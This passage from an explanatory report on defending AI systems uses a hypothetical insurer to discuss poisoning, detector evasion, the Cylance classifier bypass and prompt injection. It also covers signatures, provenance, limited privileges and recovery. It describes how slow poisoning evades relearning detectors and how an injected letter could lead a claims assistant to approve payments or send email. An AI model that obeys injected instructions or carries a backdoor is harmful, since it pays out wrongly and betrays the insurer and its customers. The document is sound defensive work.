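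The insurer could reduce repeated false alarms like these by studying who causes them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct ones. If most of the insurer's false alarms come from a few law firms, it could add those firms' letters to the detector's harmless examples or send them to a person for review.

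### Earlier attackers who adapted

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied detectors that watch programs on a single computer. A program makes system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. The detector records the short sequences of calls a program makes when nobody is attacking it, then counts unfamiliar sequences during normal use. A hijacked mail program would probably make calls in an order the detector had never recorded.

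Wagner and Soto modified a ready-made attack to imitate normal behaviour closely enough to evade a published detector called pH. They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and could predict most of what it classified as normal. Both assumptions are reasonable for widely used software, because a given version of a program behaves much the same on many computers. They tested only pH but expected the method to work on other detectors that examine sequences of events.

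They also pointed out that a hijacked program might produce wrong answers without making any unusual system calls. An intrusion detection system could do little about that, but they thought the harm to the rest of the computer would be limited. Wrong answers from the insurer's assistant could do considerable harm, because its answers determine who gets paid.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested attacks on the training of a network detector. The detector learned the main directions in which traffic normally varied and flagged traffic that departed from them. The mathematics is close to that of spectral signatures, except that here the main directions counted as normal. An attacker who could widen the range of traffic the detector learned to count as normal could later hide a flood of data meant to disable a service.

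On clean training data, the detector missed about 4% of these attacks. When attackers had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links during training, it missed 24%. Poisoning that increased slightly each week over three weeks gave a later attack a 50% chance of getting through. The group also designed a version of the detector that gave extreme traffic less influence, and it withstood the poisoning much better.

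Any detector that keeps relearning what is normal could have this weakness. Khilar's monitor for model copying caught far fewer attackers when they increased their activity slowly. A detector that was never updated would avoid the problem, but its false alarms would rise as customers bought new kinds of car and repair shops changed their invoices.

The 2019 bypass that HiddenLayer's future founders dealt with at Cylance defeated a classifier trained on examples of malware. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, while Skylight Cyber, which discovered the bypass, reported about 85%. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way.

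BlackBerry objected that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. Within days, it released changes that added checks for tampering, prevented a few features from outweighing the rest in the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop that bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still find bypasses using the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether program files were equally easy to manipulate. It advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

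### What carries over to AI systems

Signatures of known manipulated data are useful when attackers reuse that data exactly. Once somebody has identified a poisoned photograph or a malicious model file, a detector can recognise identical copies with almost no false alarms, but a tiny change to the file is enough to defeat the match. Intrusion detection has the same weakness. Wagner and Soto considered signatures "typically trivial to bypass" by slightly varying the attack, yet companies kept using them because many attackers run old attacks unchanged. A list of known jailbreaks would have the same modest value.

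Network engineers can sometimes define correct behaviour in advance. Written standards set out what a valid message looks like, and a company may know that its web server should never open the payroll files. A detector can flag departures from these rules without a statistical model of normal traffic. Nobody can write comparable rules for labelling every car photograph correctly, which is why the insurer uses machine learning. Rules for an agent's actions are more practical. The insurer can specify that an assistant handling one claim must not open another customer's file, whatever the incoming letter says.

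The fields also differ in how weaknesses are fixed. A programmer can often correct the faulty code, which stops every attack that depends on the fault. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy of Skylight Cyber said that a lasting fix would probably require Cylance to choose its features differently, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. He contrasted this with sending out a new virus signature.

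Prompt injection is harder still to patch, because the language model receives instructions and documents through the same input. Retraining may make the model ignore more injections without removing this cause. The surrounding software is easier to change. If an injection makes the insurer's assistant send an email, engineers can remove the assistant's access to email that day.

Network defenders also have better ways to share what they learn than defenders of AI systems do. They exchange signatures, addresses used by attackers and CVE numbers, which identify particular software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center's warning about Cylance lists no CVE number and leaves the severity scores blank. The CVE catalogue is built around faults in particular versions of a program, and a weakness spread through a model's weights may not fit it. Examples of attacks on AI systems are also difficult to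 share, because a letter containing injected instructions may include a customer's medical details and publishing a working attack helps others copy it.

Independent testing has a longer history in network security, but it has always been difficult. The test of signature detectors that Axelsson examined was the most ambitious of its time. Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory ran it for DARPA, the US defence research agency, on systems from several groups. The published results omitted the systems' names, and Axelsson could not check the data because of US export restrictions. Palo Alto Networks' comparison of three unnamed platforms gives buyers of AI detectors similarly little detail.

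After a real network alarm, staff know roughly what to do. They disconnect the affected computer, change passwords and restore files from a backup. A blocked prompt may need no further response, but an alarm about training data raises harder questions, such as which models have already been trained on data from the same source and what they have done since. The insurer can answer these questions only if it kept the relevant records.

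### Signed data and recorded origins

Some of the most useful protections work without recognising an attack. On 22 May 2025, the NSA (2025) announced *AI Data Security*, joint guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), one of the partners, lists encryption, digital signatures, records of where data came from, secure storage and trusted computing infrastructure among the recommended practices.

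Digital signatures, which one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors uses, are unrelated to the attack signatures used in intrusion detection. Here a supplier would sign each photograph with its private key, and the insurer would check the signature with the supplier's public key and reject any file that failed the check.

A digital signature catches any change made after signing, including a single altered pixel, and almost never rejects an intact file. It works equally well against attackers who know about it, unless they steal the private key. None of the anomaly detectors described earlier performs nearly as well.

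But a valid signature shows only who sent the file and that nobody has changed it since. A repair shop can dishonestly sign poisoned photographs, or sign a photograph without knowing that a claimant has altered it. The insurer still needs a detector for these cases, or a way to limit how much it relies on any one supplier.

A similar check helps with datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. If the publisher lists a hash of each original picture, the insurer can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy and reject any picture that a domain's new owner has substituted. The check also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized, but a developer with millions of pictures can usually spare them.

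Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Suppose 50 repair shops each supply 200 of the insurer's 10,000 photographs, and one shop is found to be dishonest. With good records, the insurer can remove all 200 of that shop's photographs and lose only 2% of the collection. It doesn't have to work out which 100 are poisoned, which several of the image detectors failed to do. Without those records, it would have to rely on a detector or discard the whole collection.

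The guidance treats anomaly detection as one measure among many. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarizes the three main risks as insecure data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift. The agencies propose anomaly detection and data cleaning to counter malicious changes. Data drift is a change in incoming data over time, often for innocent reasons. It makes anomaly detection harder because a detector that adapts to drift may also adapt to slow poisoning. Provenance can help distinguish drift from poisoning. A change in photographs from all 50 repair shops is more likely to reflect new cars or cameras than a change at only one shop.

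A detector can itself create a supply-chain risk. If the insurer sends every letter to a hosted prompt detector, the security company receives private information about the insurer's customers, and anyone who breaks into that company may get it too. Later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) urges organisations to find out which AI vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it.

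### Limiting the damage

Limited privileges reduce what an attack can do after it gets past the detector. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that existing defences don't fully prevent prompt injection. They suggest designing applications on the assumption that injections may succeed, for instance by using several language models with different permissions or by letting a model handle untrusted material only through a tightly defined interface.

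The insurer could give one language model the repair invoice but no access to payments or customer files. That model would return only the date, the parts and the price in a fixed form. Ordinary software would check that each field contained the right kind of value, and a second model would draft the reply without receiving the invoice's text. The form would have no field for a sentence telling the assistant to approve the claim. An attacker could still lie about the price, so the insurer would need to check it against the policy and typical repair costs.

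A payment limit would also help. If the assistant can approve claims only up to £500, five successful injections cost at most £2,500, compared with £25,000 if each claim were for £5,000. Attackers might respond by sending more small claims, but each would need another policy or plausible accident. The limit also adds work for staff, who must decide every larger claim.

These controls don't replace detectors. In guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to combine tools in layers and to use AI to strengthen existing security practices, not to replace them. If an insurer has already limited privileges, a detector might be worth keeping even if it misses many attacks, because each missed attack can do less harm. The insurer could also set a higher threshold to inconvenience fewer honest customers.

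The insurer has to prepare for recovery before an attack, while clean copies still exist. It should keep earlier versions of its models, the exact data used to train each one, and a log of the documents its assistant retrieved for every reply. Alston & Bird advise companies to update their incident response plans and audit their existing AI projects, and the insurer could sensibly check that these records exist at the same time.

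If the insurer discovers a poisoned batch, it can return to the last model trained without that batch, remove the supplier's photographs and train a replacement. It can also have people re-examine the claims that the affected model approved. If a retrieval store contains a false document, staff would delete it and use the log to find every customer who received an answer based on it. Going back to an earlier model won't help if the backdoor was already in a model the insurer got from someone else. The insurer would then need a replacement from a different source, and photographs and claim records that it can still trust.
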